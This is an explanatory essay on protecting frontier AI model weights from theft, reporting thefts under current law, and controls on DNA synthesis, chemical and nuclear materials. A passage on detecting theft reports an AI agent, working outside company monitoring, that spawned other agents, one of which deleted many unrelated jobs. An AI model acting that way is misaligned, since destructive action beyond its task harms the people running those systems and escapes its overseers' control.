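Anthropic put its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), into effect in May 2025. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3. Its stated goal is to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, the "most attackers" standard covers criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect its weights against these last two groups. This is consistent with its warning in June that a determined state might well gain access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5.

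*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, puts the frontier companies at roughly RAND's SL3, so apparently none has reached SL4. Even SL3 may be slightly generous, since that level is supposed to protect against insiders and Anthropic excludes sophisticated ones. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against all insiders, including the chief executive.

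OpenAI has said less about the security level it meets. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened protection of model weights, among other measures, for work on Astra and other models with advanced hacking abilities. That is an improvement, but outsiders cannot tell from it which attackers OpenAI can now stop.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found promises to protect model weights in 11 companies' policies, but independent checks are much rarer. When an outside panel graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best overall grade was a C+, and the index criticised the companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits. None of its 37 indicators is specifically about weight security. Anthropic's August report lists ten security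 controls but withholds its caveats about six of them. Some secrecy is sensible because publishing weaknesses would help thieves, but it leaves the public relying on the company's word. A reasonable compromise would be to let auditors see the details and publish only an overall verdict.

Anthropic's public safety roadmap gives some idea of how long it takes to improve security. In May 2026 the company doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, though without matching physical security, mostly to find out how much the controls would slow its staff down. It had also begun adding some of the controls to its real systems, and it aims to complete most of a longer list of improvements by July 2027.

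Protecting model weights is getting harder. Developers keep adding data centres, some run by suppliers with weaker security, and attackers can use better AI too. Anthropic expects that blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly will make weight theft more attractive by comparison.

### Noticing a theft and warning others

The theft of a model can be hard to detect because copying a file leaves the original in place. In an incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a sensitive group of computers, outside the company's monitoring. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and it might have noticed nothing if the agent had copied something instead.

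RAND notes that the most persistent intruders, including state agencies, usually go undetected for years. Many national security experts its researchers interviewed said most major state attacks they knew of had never become public. To address this, Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work in one place by January 2027 and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems.

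A warning loses most of its value if the theft is detected late. For example, if free models will match the stolen one ten months after the theft and the developer takes seven months to discover the theft, only three months of the thief's advantage remain when the warning goes out.

#### Why nobody can recall the copy

In April 2026, contractors for some of Anthropic's suppliers obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do so because the contractors had only a key and the model was still on Anthropic's servers.

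A company has no such control over copied weights. Police can seize a computer that holds a copy, and courts can order websites to take one down, but neither can show that no other copy exists. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Fixing the flaw that let the thief in only protects future models.

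#### What a warning could achieve, and what the law requires

After a theft, a quick warning from the developer could still help. Other developers could check whether they have the same weakness, since the thief may try them next. Intelligence agencies could look for buyers and further copies. The developer knows best what the stolen model is good at, and could tell health and security officials so that they can prepare for the most likely uses.

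The law only partly provides for this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. In this scenario, any injury would come months or years after the theft, when a warning would be less useful.

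The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better suited to the problem. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the authorities within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. American securities rules also require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, but that disclosure is meant for investors.

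None of these rules requires a company to tell its competitors about a theft. The three American agencies that warned about distillation asked the companies in September to share intelligence about it, and a warning about stolen weights could go through the same channels.

### Controls on materials and equipment

Controls on physical things work equally well whether the advice comes from a stolen model, a free model or a retired weapons scientist. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every country to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials. Some countries do this much better than others.

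#### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for wanting it. Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry consortium.

Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed without a new version. At the start of 2026, the United States still had no law requiring all suppliers to screen. The European Commission had proposed one for the EU in December 2025.

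Screening would probably be most effective against a group that can't give a credible reason for its order. It would hinder specialists at a recognised institution less, and it wouldn't stop anyone who already has the organism, as the researcher with the animal virus in Anthropic's cases probably did. Screening software also needs regular updates as AI changes what people can design.

The treaty against biological weapons does not make up for this, since it bans them but has no inspectors.

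#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has more than 190 member countries. It bans making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, so it would cover a molecule newly invented by an AI system. Members must declare industrial plants that handle listed chemicals, admit international inspectors to them, and make violations a crime under their own law. Japan passed such a law within weeks of Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway.

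Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention suit factories better than small secret workshops. Finding those workshops falls mainly to the police and to suppliers who notice odd orders. Members can demand an inspection of another member at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. A government may also break its promise. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons after it joined.

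#### Nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that none of their nuclear material has gone missing. Inspectors compare each country's records with what they find, and use cameras and seals between visits. Many countries have accepted a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to some sites where there should be no nuclear material.

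These checks are aimed at governments. A separate convention on physical protection, which countries strengthened in 2016, is more relevant to theft and terrorism because it requires its members to guard the material.

The existing nuclear powers have to accept few or no inspections. The inspection system also depends on access that a government can withdraw. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted the inspectors, and for months they could not confirm where its enriched uranium was. The system is still the strongest physical barrier, because no advice can replace fissile material.

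### Limiting the harm and punishing those responsible

If a team uses a biological weapon, early detection and treatment can reduce the number of deaths. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for signs of an outbreak. In 2020, British regulators authorised the first fully tested coronavirus vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to reduce that time to 100 days for future epidemics.

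These defences also protect against natural disease, so they are worth having even if nobody steals a model. They help most with contagious diseases, because doctors have time to act before most people are infected. A chemical attack can kill within minutes, and vaccines don't protect against it.

Deterrence requires working out who was responsible, which may be slow even with a physical sample to study. In 2001, somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI did not settle on a suspect until 2008, and he, a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory, died before he could be charged. A 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

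Tracing the advice to a particular model would be harder still. Investigators can sometimes trace nuclear material to the plant that made it, but they could not tell from a finished weapon which model its makers had consulted. They would need evidence from the break-in or the team's computers. Threats to punish the theft or the weapon's use are therefore more credible than threats to punish the consultation.

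If a state shares its stolen copy with an armed group, others may trace the copy back to the state and hold it responsible for what the group does. That risk may persuade a cautious government to keep the weights to itself, but it would have done little to deter Aum's leaders.

The measures therefore affect different holders, as this rough comparison shows:

| Measure | Affects most | Affects least |
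|---|---|---|
| **Security of the weights** | Criminals, ordinary insiders and weaker states | The most capable states |
| **DNA screening** | Cells and groups that buy from commercial suppliers | States with their own laboratories |
| **Chemical controls** | Groups that need industrial supplies, and states that fear exposure | States willing to break the treaty |
| **Nuclear safeguards and guards** | Anyone without fissile material | Existing nuclear powers |
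| **Surveillance and vaccines** | Anyone using a contagious disease | Users of chemical or nuclear weapons |
| **Attribution and punishment** | States and their sponsored groups | Groups indifferent to their own survival |

### What the measures cost

Tighter security slows research. The experts RAND consulted argued most about the measures that would do the most harm to companies' productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to its weights to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A company that adopts such measures alone may fall behind one that does not, which is an argument for rules that apply to all companies. Strict vetting could also drive away foreign researchers with no connection to any government.

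Similar problems arise in biology. Screening adds cost and delay to orders that are nearly all harmless, and identity checks may be hardest on scientists at small or little-known institutions. Suppliers that screen can also lose customers to those that don't. Legally requiring all suppliers to screen would remove that disadvantage, but not the delay. Blocking biology questions on hosted models and filtering the training data both burden the same scientists, though filtering also limits what a thief gets.

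A more basic objection is that these measures only delay small teams from getting a comparable model, since open-weight models may match a stolen one within a year. Protecting the weights also doesn't stop others from catching up by learning the techniques behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these techniques are harder to contain than the weights, because they are spread across documents, software and people's heads, and some can leak in a brief conversation.

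Protecting any single model helps only for a limited time. But developers keep producing better ones, and a company that protects each new model keeps potential thieves about ten months behind, as long as the current lag persists. Ten months is nearly as long as the first coronavirus vaccine took to develop, and about three times the 100-day target for future vaccines. Defenders can use that time to test how much the newest model can help with weapons design, improve screening software and begin work on treatments before the same capability is widely available.

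The time gained by protecting model weights therefore does much less good if nobody uses it to strengthen physical controls. If a company spends heavily on protecting its weights but governments leave DNA screening voluntary, the company has only postponed the problem. Stronger physical controls would remain useful after free models caught up. They would also protect against states that no developer can yet stop from stealing a model, at least where those states still lack the materials for a weapon.
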